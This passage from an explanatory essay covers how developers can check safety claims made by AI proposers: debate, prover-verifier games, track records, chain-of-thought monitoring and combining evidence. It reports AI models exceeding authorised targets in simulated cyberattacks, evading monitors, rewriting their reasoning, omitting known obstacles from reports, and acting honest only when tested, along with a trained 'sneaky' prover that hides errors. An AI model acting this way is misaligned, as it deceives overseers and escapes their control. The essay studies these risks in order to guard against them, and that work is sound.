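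In the prime-number debate, the estimator can give each of the ten ranges a 10% chance of containing the factor. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so it will probably choose a range without one, where the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover divides that range into ten again, the next estimates will usually be off by only about one point. The prover therefore gains very little from an argument that neither side can check.

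Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, with this method, an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover while using a comparable amount of computation. They also prove that an honest prover can win, but only if it can answer every smaller claim correctly and its argument is "stable", meaning that slight doubts about the parts can't greatly change the conclusion.

Suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works. Even if nine of those 40 were flawed, most of the studies would still support the drug, so the argument is fairly stable. An argument with 100 independent steps that must all be correct is much less stable, since 99% confidence in each step gives only 37% confidence in the whole.

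The method rejects unstable arguments, even correct ones. For safety proposals, rejecting a sound argument is a better mistake than accepting a flawed one, but a developer might have to give up sound proposals that rest on a long chain of reasoning, or ask the proposer for several separate lines of evidence. The computation needed for the guarantee grows roughly eightfold with each additional claim in a split, so the prover must divide its argument into only a few parts at a time.

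An earlier version of the 2025 paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by a faulty definition of stability. Three of its authors found and corrected the error. People who rely on an oversight method also rely on the argument that it works, which needs checking like any other argument.

### What debate experiments have found

In early experiments, people judged answers to questions about long passages they had not read, while debaters who had read the passage argued for different answers. Debates of only one or two turns did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), human debaters could quote the passage and judges could respond between turns. Debate then worked better than "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, debate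 helped with strong human debaters but not with GPT-4. Safety reviewers also rarely have a passage that contains the answer.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which people already held strong views. They asked 68 people, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether claims were true. Researchers had already checked each claim against scientific papers. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, and the participant could question them. In others, a single copy argued for a position that was right about half the time. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

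| Judges | Correct before and after a debate | Correct before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate improved accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. Among sceptical judges, its 4.7-point lead over the single adviser could have been due to chance. Debate most clearly helped judges who were already right to keep their answer. When a judge began with the correct answer and a single adviser argued against it, the judge kept that answer only 49% of the time. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23% of sessions with a single adviser and 9% of debates.

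Debate had an advantage because one debater always defended the true answer. The comparison therefore shows that hearing both sides is safer than relying on an adviser who is wrong half the time, but not that it is better than relying on one who is usually right. After a debate, judges still misjudged 30% of the claims, and the most confident judges were often overconfident. A developer could not rely on a review with that error rate to decide whether to release a dangerous system.

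More recently, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tested whether debate can improve a model during training. It found that debate kept an AI judge accurate as training continued. The trained model also reached a higher peak accuracy than with ordinary AI feedback, and did not get worse afterwards. Wells and colleagues reported a less encouraging result, so the details of the method probably matter a good deal.

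*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studied the narrower question of whether a critic's argument helps a weaker judge grade a stronger model's answers, and found that it does. It also cites a 2025 study that is a reason for caution. That study compared four oversight methods in the form of games. For the same gap in ability between the overseer and the overseen system, debate succeeded more often than the other three methods, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger.

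### Arguments trained to be checkable

Developers can train the proposer to write arguments that a weaker judge can follow, instead of improving the judge. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), using school-level mathematics problems with known answers. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, judged them.

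The verifier first learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover then trained in two roles, earning a reward in its "helpful" role for correct solutions that the verifier rated as correct, and in its "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that the verifier rated as correct. The next round began with a new verifier, whose training included solutions from both roles, so it learned to detect the sneaky prover's latest misleading solutions. As the verifier became harder to fool, the helpful prover had to write solutions that a weaker model could recognise as correct.

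The researchers also gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. When they trained a prover only to get the right answer, its solutions became long and eventually almost unreadable, and people judged them less accurately. Over successive rounds of the two-role training, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, even though only the small model had taken part in the training. In a pilot study that the team considered potentially flawed, people also became worse at catching the sneaky prover's errors. The method therefore also produces a model that is good at hiding mistakes, which researchers could use to test critics but would have to keep away from real work.

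Training the prover to be checkable made it less accurate, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% for the one trained only for correctness. For a safety proposal, a developer might gladly accept a less capable proposer whose errors people could see. That tradeoff is harder to accept if only the most capable proposer can find a method that works.

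Kim and Lee tried to avoid this drawback by dividing the work between two models. A solver learns only to find the right answer. A translator then rewrites the solution so that a weaker verifier can check it, and is rewarded for keeping the same answer.

| Small model on school-level mathematics | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
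| One prover, trained in the earlier way | 22.3% |

The translator kept almost all of the solver's accuracy. Part of the difference from the earlier method may instead be because the single prover had no room to reason before writing its solution. Kim and Lee also did not test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check, so they have shown only that accuracy need not fall.

As with ChatGPT's Lean translation of a faulty proof, a translated solution may not match the reasoning that produced the answer, so it could mislead a reviewer who takes it as evidence of how the solver reached that answer.

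The verifier's size also matters. The original method worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's training compute. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions were hard to read. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it stopped becoming harder to fool. Better settings might have fixed both problems. If not, the failure with the small verifier is a warning for human reviewers, who could end up in the same position as models keep improving.

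Both studies also needed problems with known answers to tell the helpful prover from the sneaky one. Developers would have to train the proposer on questions people can already answer, then hope that its arguments stay checkable when it makes claims about future systems.

### When the judge is an AI

People are too slow to judge the thousands of arguments that training requires, so an AI usually does it, but AI judges can be persuaded to reject correct answers. Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, asked AI judges to choose between a true answer, explained neutrally, and a false one, defended persuasively. The judges sometimes chose the false answer, and some were very confident when they did. The judges were small models, and nobody could rebut the false answer, so a modern judge in a full debate should do better. *Assessing and Explaining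 the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that larger models and those trained to reason are harder to persuade.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* gives its result in the title. If this holds generally, a developer can't test a debate method on people and then replace them with a cheap AI judge during training. Rahman and colleagues, however, found that AI judges were about as accurate as people after a debate (69.8% against 70.1%), and reached 78.5% when given human-like backgrounds and beliefs.

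Occasional random mistakes by a judge matter less than consistent ones, because training can teach debaters to exploit a consistent mistake. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* cites theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues in which systematic errors by the judge let dishonest debaters win. A jury of varied judges may reduce this danger. Developers can measure it by regularly comparing the AI judge's decisions with careful human ones, using arguments from the latest stage of training. Regular comparison matters because a judge may become much less accurate within months as the debaters adapt to it.

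### Shared blind spots and disputed judgements

A critic that is a copy of the proposer, or comes from the same developer, may have learned the same mistakes. A reviewer can easily overlook this because the critic may still find plenty of flaws.

Suppose one critic finds eight real flaws in a proposal and a second finds six, four of which the first also found. The second critic found half of the flaws that the first found. If the critics work independently, the second has probably found about half of all the flaws, so there are about 12 in total. The critics have found ten different flaws between them, so about two remain undiscovered. Biologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many fish are in a lake.

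But if the proposal had ten more flaws of a kind that neither critic can recognise, the critics' reports would be the same and the estimate would still be two. Using critics from different developers helps if they miss different kinds of flaws. Bowkis and colleagues suggest planting flaws, but this would reveal a kind that both critics miss only if somebody thought to plant flaws of that kind.

Debate and critics have another limit that would remain even if every AI system involved were honest and independent. A debate may end in a small question that is still hard to judge, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately faulty model reveals about a future agent. Bowkis and colleagues point out that most existing methods assume one person can answer each such question correctly. But experts may disagree, and the debaters may have no simpler fact that would settle the disagreement. Existing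 methods also have no good way to combine uncertain answers that depend on one another.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest measuring how much such methods help by trying them on questions that specialists can answer and other people can't. For example, people who know no chemistry could judge a debate about a chemical reaction, and a chemist could then mark their decisions. If debate brings non-specialists close to the chemist's accuracy, that is good evidence that it extends human judgement. The test can't show what would happen on questions that specialists also get wrong.

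### Whether the model has only learned to recognise tests

In the six-claim example, the check on the fourth claim works only if the disguised tests contain no clue that the model can use to tell them from real conversations. To look for such clues, the reviewer gives a critic 500 disguised conversations and 500 real ones and asks what distinguishes them. Suppose the critic reports that the people in the disguised tests never make spelling mistakes, which someone can confirm in a few minutes. The team then adds spelling mistakes to 1,000 disguised conversations and repeats the test. If the share of deceptive answers rises from 6% to 15%, the model was probably relying on the clue, and at least part of the improvement did not come from honesty. If the share stays at 6%, that clue probably didn't matter, though another one might.

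Debate can help when the proposer disputes the importance of a clue. The proposer might say that the model ignores spelling, while its opponent says that the model uses spelling to recognise tests. Before anyone runs the new test, each debater writes down the result it expects. A person then only has to compare the result with the two predictions, not judge which debater has the better theory of how the model works.

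The opponent may have good reason to doubt the claim without being able to name a clue. Suppose a program learns to tell disguised tests from real conversations 90% of the time, but nobody can work out how. The model may or may not notice the same difference. As in the debate about the prime number, the opponent suspects a flaw that it cannot locate. In a prover-estimator debate, it could at least put a probability on that suspicion. The developer should then keep the claim on the list of trusted claims, even if the proposer has answered every specific objection.

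To train a proposer to write checkable arguments about this claim, researchers would need models for which they already know the answer. They could build 50 small models that behave honestly only when they recognise a test, and 50 that are honest everywhere. The proposer, playing both helpful and sneaky roles, would then argue about which kind each model is. This might make its arguments about those 100 models much easier to check. But if the model in the safety proposal has learned to recognise tests, it did so by accident. Experts could reasonably disagree about how much researchers can learn about it from the 100 artificial cases.

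## When to rely on the proposer itself

Some claims in a safety proposal remain unsettled after every proof, test and debate. A developer may still have grounds to accept such a claim because of who made it, just as a patient who can't assess a diagnosis may accept it from a doctor with a good record. Carlsmith would call this process-focused evaluation. Evidence about an AI proposer can come from its record on tasks with known answers, studies of how its skills carry over to other tasks, and its reasoning and internal workings.

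### What a clean record supports

Suppose reviewers compare 300 of a proposer's past answers with known correct ones and find no serious errors. A proposer that makes serious errors on 1% of such tasks would have a 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, chance of a clean record, and one with a higher error rate would have a smaller chance. This is what statisticians mean by 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. When reviewers find no serious errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is roughly three divided by the number of tasks, so showing a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean tasks.

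The calculation assumes that the tasks are separate and that reviewers notice every serious error. If either assumption fails, the same clean record supports a much weaker conclusion.

| What the 300 clean tasks were like | Highest error rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| Separate tasks, every serious error noticed | 1% |
| Separate tasks, half of serious errors noticed | 2% |
| Separate tasks, a tenth of serious errors noticed | 10% |
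| Variations on only 30 problems, every serious error noticed | about 10% |

Even a 1% chance of serious error per answer may be too high. If a safety assessment relies on 50 such answers, there is about a 40% chance that at least one is seriously wrong.

A proposer's record on one kind of task is also no evidence of its reliability on another, and it can be hard to tell which tasks are of the same kind. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 launch announcement for that model, says users can delegate tasks to it with greater confidence. OpenAI had tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did in the test.

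The UK's AI Security Institute got a very different result, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. In simulated cybersecurity tasks, Astra completed an unauthorised attack on outsiders' software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did this much less often when researchers stated explicitly that anything they had not listed was off limits. Both tests measured whether a model stays within its instructions, but they ranked the two models in opposite orders.

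A scheming proposer could also earn a clean record by behaving well whenever it expected a check, so the record is useful only alongside separate evidence that the proposer isn't scheming.

### From checkable tasks to hard-to-supervise ones

Developers want to train an AI on tasks people can grade and then rely on it for tasks people can't grade. Bowkis and colleagues call the task the developer cares about the "true task" and the easier substitute a "training proxy". In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests.

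Skill at predicting the results of existing honesty tests might well carry over to designing experiments, because both tasks reward an understanding of why models behave as they do. But if the tests don't really measure honesty, the AI learns to predict a faulty measure. People also can't check how well the skill carries over, because that would require grading the experiments the AI designs, and they used prediction as a proxy because they couldn't grade them.

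Models already do well at some fuzzy tasks, such as writing. This is a common reason for optimism, but it is weak evidence that skills spread to hard-to-supervise tasks. Bowkis and colleagues argue that people judge writing fairly reliably, so developers can train on those judgements directly.

A clean record isn't enough to show that a proposer can be relied on. One proposer might try to be right, while another might try to say whatever a careful reviewer would approve. On tasks where careful reviewers are always right, both give the same answers, so their records are the same. They differ only on tasks where reviewers are wrong, and those are the tasks the developer wants help with.

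Ryan Greenblatt suggests a partial way round the problem in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, published in February 2026. Researchers can weaken the checking on purpose and see what happens. Suppose they train three copies of a model on the same research questions, with graders who have different amounts of time. Specialists then take a week over each answer to establish how often each copy is right. These invented figures show two possible outcomes:

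| Graders' time per answer during training | Accuracy if the skill carries over | Accuracy if the model learned to satisfy its graders |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 78% | 52% |
| 1 hour | 80% | 66% |
| 1 day | 81% | 79% |

In the first outcome, accuracy barely depends on the quality of the grading, so the model may also do well on questions that even the best graders struggle with. In the second, accuracy depends heavily on the grading, so the developer should expect errors on questions that nobody can grade well.

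This partly answers the institute's objection, because the specialists know the answers and can measure how well the skill has transferred. The developer still has to assume that the gap between careful specialists and the truth resembles the gap between hurried graders and careful specialists. If the specialists all make the same mistake, the experiment won't reveal it.

### Yudkowsky's question to Clymer

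In February 2025 Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, argued that "passing the buck" to AI agents could be at least as safe as leaving people in charge, though he did not claim it would be safe in absolute terms. In his usage, developers have passed the buck once agents do most of a company's AI research and human oversight no longer makes much difference to safety.

Yudkowsky asked what simple principle leads from people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones to an AI whose arguments deserve trust. His example was Open Philanthropy, a foundation that, by his account, believed in 2020 that human-level AI would arrive around 2050. Suppose it held essay contests about what it was getting wrong, and its judges always gave the prize to a reassuring essay. How could it use those judgements to train an AI that would tell it the forecast was groundless? Training can turn an ability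 to recognise solutions into an ability to produce them, but Yudkowsky argued that if the judges can't recognise solutions, training finds the flaws in their judgement instead.

Clymer agreed that training an AI to tell people what they want to hear would fail. He proposed starting with an AI that faithfully imitates a top researcher doing three months of work. Copies of it would build and check an imitation that could work for six months, which would do the same for one that could work for twelve, and so on up to decades. Each step would be small, so the copies might notice and repair whatever had gone wrong. He compared this to a ball that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl after a gentle push, but said he didn't know whether the comparison would hold in practice.

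He later explained that the chain was mainly an illustration. He expected developers to train agents mostly on tasks that can be graded automatically, then finish with some that are hard to check. In that last stage, people would judge whether an agent changed its mind in response to new evidence as sensibly as the most sensible people do, rather than reward it for repeating their own views about alignment.

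That answers part of Yudkowsky's question, since the judges might recognise a fair response to evidence even if they disliked the conclusion. But judges who prefer reassuring essays may also overrate reassuring evidence, and an AI trained on their opinions of its reasoning would learn to do the same. Clymer's answer is most convincing where an experiment eventually corrects the reasoning, as happened with the aether, and weaker where people must act on a forecast before they can test it.

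Other participants objected to the chain. One argued that some work has to happen in sequence, so several researchers with three months each can't always replace one who has six. They also said that combining safe parts doesn't generally produce a safe whole, and that an organisation called Ought had tried a similar way of dividing up work years earlier without success.

Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could train an AI to imitate him successfully without it becoming dangerous. Clymer said it wouldn't surprise him if such an AI became dangerous, and that preventing this was most of the work left for human researchers. Someone then asked what a developer should do after catching an imitation that was secretly planning to misbehave, since training it until the detector stops flagging it may only teach it to hide. One suggestion was to use the detector only to reject models, then train a new model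 by a different method. This puts less pressure on models to fool the detector, but a developer who rejects enough models may eventually accept one that fools it.

Another objection is that even an AI that isn't scheming could be honest on every task people can check and still reason badly about an unfamiliar one. Similarly, a sincerely kind musician might ruin the economy if put in charge of it. Clymer replied that developers must show separately that their agents are as skilled as top human experts, and he expected ordinary tests of behaviour to be enough. On hard-to-supervise tasks, however, people may have no reliable way to grade such tests.

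Clymer and Yudkowsky were also using different standards. Clymer compared the agents with the human researchers who would otherwise stay in charge, and who would make many mistakes themselves. If those researchers can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones, an AI that only matches them doesn't meet Yudkowsky's standard.

### What deferring to AI would require

Greenblatt uses "deferring" to mean letting AI systems do virtually all the work of building safer successors, handling outside dangers and making strategic decisions. He assumes that developers have dealt with scheming separately. Accepting a single claim from a proposer on trust is a far smaller step. Greenblatt expects developers to defer on some tasks, while still checking others, well before they defer on everything.

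To be relied on, the AI would need good judgement on questions where feedback is poor or absent, and it would have to make a real effort on work that nobody can check. It would have to maintain both for months, while thousands or even hundreds of thousands of copies each did the equivalent of perhaps a decade or two of human work.

Greenblatt aims for AI whose judgement roughly matches that of a top human safety researcher. He thinks this is probably good enough, even though such researchers disagree strongly with one another, because experiments could settle many of the disagreements and AI labour would make it feasible to pursue several approaches at once.

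Like Clymer, he hopes that the systems will correct themselves. If the first systems are good enough to make their successors more trustworthy than themselves, their initial faults should shrink with each generation. He feels fairly confident that something like this is possible, but says it is unclear how it works and how hard it is to achieve. He guesses that, given a good start, the systems would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with only about a month's lead over competitors, but he is very unsure how anyone would calculate the chance that deferring goes well.

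#### The case for handing over early

Greenblatt argues that a developer that is going to defer to its AI should do so when the AI is only slightly more capable than the job requires. He expects weaker systems to be less likely to scheme and easier to oversee during training. If something goes wrong, people also have a better chance of regaining control.

He thinks waiting for a smarter system would gain little speed, because one that only matched top experts might already work more than 30 times as fast as they do. That system could then decide whether to build a smarter one, and study the question for far longer than people could.

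His case depends on the developer being short of time. He considers a rushed handover hugely risky and would much rather have more time for safety work. The minimum ability an AI needs for the handover may also be dangerously high. To judge unfamiliar questions well, it may have to learn from as little data as a top expert needs. If so, the same AI could become far superhuman by training on more data than anyone meets in a lifetime. An early handover also gives up the chance that something else will reduce the danger first, such as an agreement between governments to slow down.

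When a single claim has to be taken on trust, the same reasoning favours asking the weakest model that can do the job. An older model with a long track record may be a better source than a newer one that argues more impressively.

### Tests with answers the proposer has not seen

A test of judgement needs hard questions with answers that somebody can look up. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research that finished after the AI's training cut-off. The AI can't have memorised the results, and older models can be tested on more of them because their cut-offs are earlier.

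Suppose a proposer predicts the outcomes of 100 experiments and is 90% confident in each prediction. If that confidence is justified, about 90 will come true, and the number should fall between 84 and 96 roughly 95% of the time. If only 75 come true, reviewers learn that the proposer is overconfident and by how much, and can discount its confidence in similar predictions.

Published results are a skewed sample, because researchers are more likely to publish methods that worked. If 85 of 100 published experiments succeeded, a proposer that always predicted success would be right 85% of the time without understanding any of them. The developer can guard against this by adding failed experiments from its own records.

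A harder version would give an agent the notes, code and meeting records of a finished project up to some point, then compare its next steps with the human team's. Greenblatt also points to organisations' unpublished conceptual research, including some at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Reviewers could check whether a proposer reproduces this research or improves on it. Reproducing it would show that the proposer reasons like those researchers, who may be wrong.

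He also suggests asking for forecasts from an AI that has never trained on forecasting. To do well, it would have to work out for itself how to study the question and weigh conflicting evidence. An AI that had practised on thousands of graded forecasts might instead have learned tricks that don't work elsewhere.

A developer that plans to rely on an AI for five months can first run a one-month trial. At 50 times human speed, that trial would contain about four years of work. But people might need many months or years to check that much conceptual research, so a long trial is most informative where the results are quick to check.

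### Reading the proposer's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. This text can reveal things that a finished proposal leaves out. For example, a reviewer might find a passage saying that the method works less well on larger models, followed by a decision not to mention it.

Reasoning that contains no such admission is weaker evidence. Suppose a proposer with an undisclosed doubt would reveal it in its reasoning 80% of the time, and reviewers wrongly see signs of doubt in 5% of honest cases. A reviewer who starts out 50% confident that there is no undisclosed doubt should be about 83% confident after finding no sign of one in the reasoning. If the proposer would reveal the doubt only 30% of the time, the reviewer's confidence should rise only to about 58%.

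OpenAI's tests suggest that models are moving in that direction. Its September 2026 safety report on Astra, called a system card, found a "substantial decrease" in monitorability (quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*). OpenAI defines monitorability as how much incriminating information about a model's misbehaviour appears in its chain of thought (quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*). The decrease appeared both in OpenAI's standard tests and in tests that encouraged Astra to evade monitoring.

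OpenAI also measured how often models could alter their written reasoning when told to. For reasoning of moderate length, Financial Express gives these figures:

| Model | Followed instructions to alter its reasoning |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

In some successful simulated attacks, Astra wrote no reasoning at all and only issued commands to software tools.

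OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* gives reasons not to read too much into the evidence that Astra could evade monitors. That evidence comes largely from tests in which Astra was instructed to evade them. OpenAI found no sign of coded reasoning hidden in ordinary text, and thinks evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. A safety proposal usually needs a lot of reasoning. Astra was also less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions, although the graders may have missed some violations if they relied partly on its reasoning.

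The decline continued in the next release. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), as quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, states that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitoring in some tests and more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Such omissions are a serious fault in a proposer, because a reviewer may have no other way to learn about the obstacles.

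Design choices could make models' reasoning even harder to read. Astra reportedly uses a looped transformer, a network that runs data through the same layers several times, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing anything down. Several safety experts told Fortune (*Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture*, 2026) that they worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer read models' reasoning at all. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to work towards an industry standard for monitorability. Pachocki co-authored a 2025 paper that called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

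Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it works. OpenAI is investigating monitors that use them. In principle, such a monitor could detect a doubt the model never writes down. But Greenblatt notes that researchers would first have to test it on cases where they know the answer, then find reasons to think it works in other cases. For example, a monitor that recognises known lies about arithmetic may not recognise an undisclosed doubt about a safety method.

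Inspecting a proposer's reasoning and activations is a better way to detect dishonesty than error. If the proposer sincerely but wrongly believes that its method will work on a much more capable model, reviewers will find no hidden doubt in either, though they may catch a mistake in the written reasoning.

### Whether the improvement will last in the successor

The fifth claim in the six-claim example is that training will keep a more capable successor from deceiving people. A proposer could build a track record on this kind of claim by predicting what happened when developers applied a training method to each new generation of models.

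Suppose a developer has six generations of models, and so five steps between generations. At each step it tries 40 training methods, and the proposer predicts whether each method's improvement will last. All 200 predictions are correct. If they were independent tests, the developer could be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1.5%.

But the 40 predictions at each step are about the same new model. If that model had been much better at recognising tests, for example, most of the methods might have failed together. In the worst case, the record amounts to five separate tests, and five tests without a failure are compatible with an error rate as high as 45%. Training extra families of small models would help much more than trying more methods at each step, because it would add steps, though small models may not behave like large ones.

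The next step may also differ from the previous five. For example, if the successor is the first model that can reliably tell a disguised test from ordinary use, the proposer has no track record with models of that kind.

The reviewer should still read the proposer's reasoning and ask the proposer directly what might make the method fail. If the reviewer finds in the reasoning that the improvement shrank from one generation to the next, and the proposal leaves this out, the reviewer has good grounds to reject the claim. If the proposer expresses no doubt, it may not have thought of the problem.

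The proposer's record is good enough for choosing which method to try first on an isolated successor, where a wrong prediction wastes a training run, but not for replacing the tests on that successor. The claim therefore stays on the list of trusted claims, with a note that the record covers 200 predictions but only five steps.

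## Combining the evidence and deciding whether to act

After checking each claim in a proposal, a developer still has to decide whether to act on it. The evidence may include a proof, several experiments, a debate and the proposer's track record, each of which leaves some doubt. Even if every piece is correct, the developer can reach a badly wrong conclusion by treating doubts that share a cause as unrelated.

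### Ten papers and one assumption

Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes ten papers, each with evidence that its successor isn't scheming. They give no figures, but invented ones show how the evidence could add up. Suppose each paper is certain to be favourable if the successor is safe, and has a 50% chance of being favourable if it isn't. Each favourable paper then doubles the odds that the successor is safe. If the papers are independent, ten favourable ones raise the odds 1,024-fold, so a developer who started with even odds should be 99.9% confident that the successor is safe.

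Now suppose all ten papers rely on the same theory of why AI agents behave as they do, and the theory has a 20% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, the papers are favourable whether or not the system is safe. In 2,000 such cases, half of them with a safe system, all 1,000 safe systems get ten favourable papers. So do 200 of the unsafe systems because the theory is wrong, and about one more by chance. Of the 1,201 systems with ten favourable papers, 1,000 are safe, which is 83%.

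In general, if *n* papers share an assumption that has a probability *q* of being false, they multiply the odds by

1 / ((1 − *q*)/2ⁿ + *q*).

However many papers the agent writes, this can never exceed 1/*q*, which is 5 in the example.

| Evidence | Odds multiplied by | Confidence, starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent papers | 1,024 | 99.9% |
| Ten papers on one assumption, 20% likely to be false | 5 | 83% |
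| A hundred papers on that assumption | 5 | 83% |
| Two sets of five papers on unrelated assumptions, each 20% likely to be false | 20 | 95% |
| Ten papers on one assumption, 2% likely to be false | 48 | 98% |

A developer who has the ten papers would therefore gain almost nothing from ninety more of the same kind. An experiment that tested the shared theory and cut the chance that it is wrong from 20% to 2% would be far more useful.

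### Finding what the evidence shares

Papers can share errors because the same model wrote them, the same people reviewed them, or they use the same methods. Bowkis and colleagues add that agents inherit the biases of the reward model, the program that scored their answers in training. A reviewer can easily find some of these connections by listing the assumptions behind each paper and marking the ones that appear more than once.

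Other connections are harder to find, because a group of papers can be connected even when no two of them seem to be. Suppose three tests each miss a fault half the time. In a quarter of cases, all three miss it. In each remaining quarter, a different test is the only one to miss it. Any two tests then both miss the fault a quarter of the time, as independent tests would, so a reviewer who compared them in pairs would find no connection. But all three miss it together a quarter of the time, while independent tests would do so only an eighth of the time.

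The connections can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to influence its own training, every paper that assumed this was impossible would become unreliable at once.

One remedy is a Bayesian network, a diagram with probabilities attached in which arrows run from each assumption to the results that depend on it. For the ten papers, it would have one box for the theory, another for whether the system is safe, and arrows from both to all ten papers. A computer can then do the calculation above for much larger arguments. People building the network have to state what the papers have in common, but they can't include an assumption that nobody has noticed, and they often have to guess the probabilities.

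A developer could also rely on fewer papers. If an agent picks the most important ones, the developer has to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues instead suggest having an agent write a few new papers that summarize the whole collection's findings. A separate agent reads only the new papers and tries to predict the conclusions of the originals. More accurate predictions indicate a better summary. People could then read everything the assessment depends on. However, if the original papers all share a mistaken theory, a summary that repeats the mistake would score well.

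Bowkis and colleagues would also test how well agents combine connected evidence, using sets of related events whose outcomes are known. If an agent did well, that would justify some confidence in its arithmetic, but it might still miss a connection specific to alignment research.

### How much checking is worth paying for

Checks take money and time, so a developer also has to decide when to stop. A check is worth its cost *C* if

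*C* < *p* × *d* × *L*,

where *p* is the chance that the claim is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check would catch the error, and *L* is the loss from acting on it.

Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that acting on it if it is wrong would waste a $2 million training run. An independent replication that would catch the error 60% of the time is worth up to 0.1 × 0.6 × $2 million, or $120,000. If the replication costs $30,000, the developer should pay for it.

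If the claim passes, the chance that it is wrong falls to about 4.3%. A second replication, equally good and independent of the first, would be worth about $51,000. But if the second team used the same method and would catch only 5% of the errors the first team missed, its work would be worth about $4,300, not enough to justify paying another $30,000.

The rule assumes that the developer will change its plans if the check finds an error. It also leaves out false alarms. If the replication wrongly rejected 5% of sound claims, and each rejection caused a delay costing $500,000, false alarms would add about $22,500 to the expected cost, but the first replication would still be worthwhile.

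OpenAI estimated that expanding the automated monitoring of its models in August 2026 added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If running those models cost $10 million, monitoring would cost another $2 million. If there were a 5% chance of a serious incident and monitoring had a 50% chance of stopping it, monitoring would pay for itself if an incident would cost more than $80 million.

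### Irreversible losses and unknown risks

Average outcomes are a reasonable guide only when a developer can recover from a loss, because gains elsewhere can then make up for it. A developer that takes 100 independent gambles, each with a 1% chance of irreversible disaster, has only a 37% chance of avoiding disaster, even if every gamble looked worthwhile on average.

The rule also gives no sensible stopping point when the possible loss is enormous. If the loss is human extinction, almost any further check seems worth doing. A company that counts only its own losses may instead do too few checks. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi accepts that some damage during training may be tolerable if the developer can easily pay for it and does. He thinks potentially unlimited damage is a very different matter.

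Often nobody knows the chance of error either. If it could be anything from 0.1% to 20%, the replication in the example is worth between $1,200 and $240,000. Asking the proposer how confident it is doesn't help much, because the developer needs to check its judgement too.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes that safety claims should require stronger evidence the more severe and harder to reverse their possible failures are. Navaie doesn't set a numerical target like those in aviation, because alignment researchers have no comparable accident records or list of ways a system can fail. Developers can't use this principle to determine exactly when to stop checking, but it implies that a claim about whether a model will escape human control should get more scrutiny than one about running costs, even if both seem equally likely to be true.

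Current research may fall well short of this standard. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations. The sample was tiny and only one person classified the papers, but the result suggests that researchers find it easier to admit doubts about their work than to have someone else investigate them.

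### Releasing a system in stages

A developer that can't estimate the chance of error can often still reduce the loss by starting with a small trial, like the one suggested for the successor, and widening access only if the results are good. This staged deployment also provides evidence about the chance of error.

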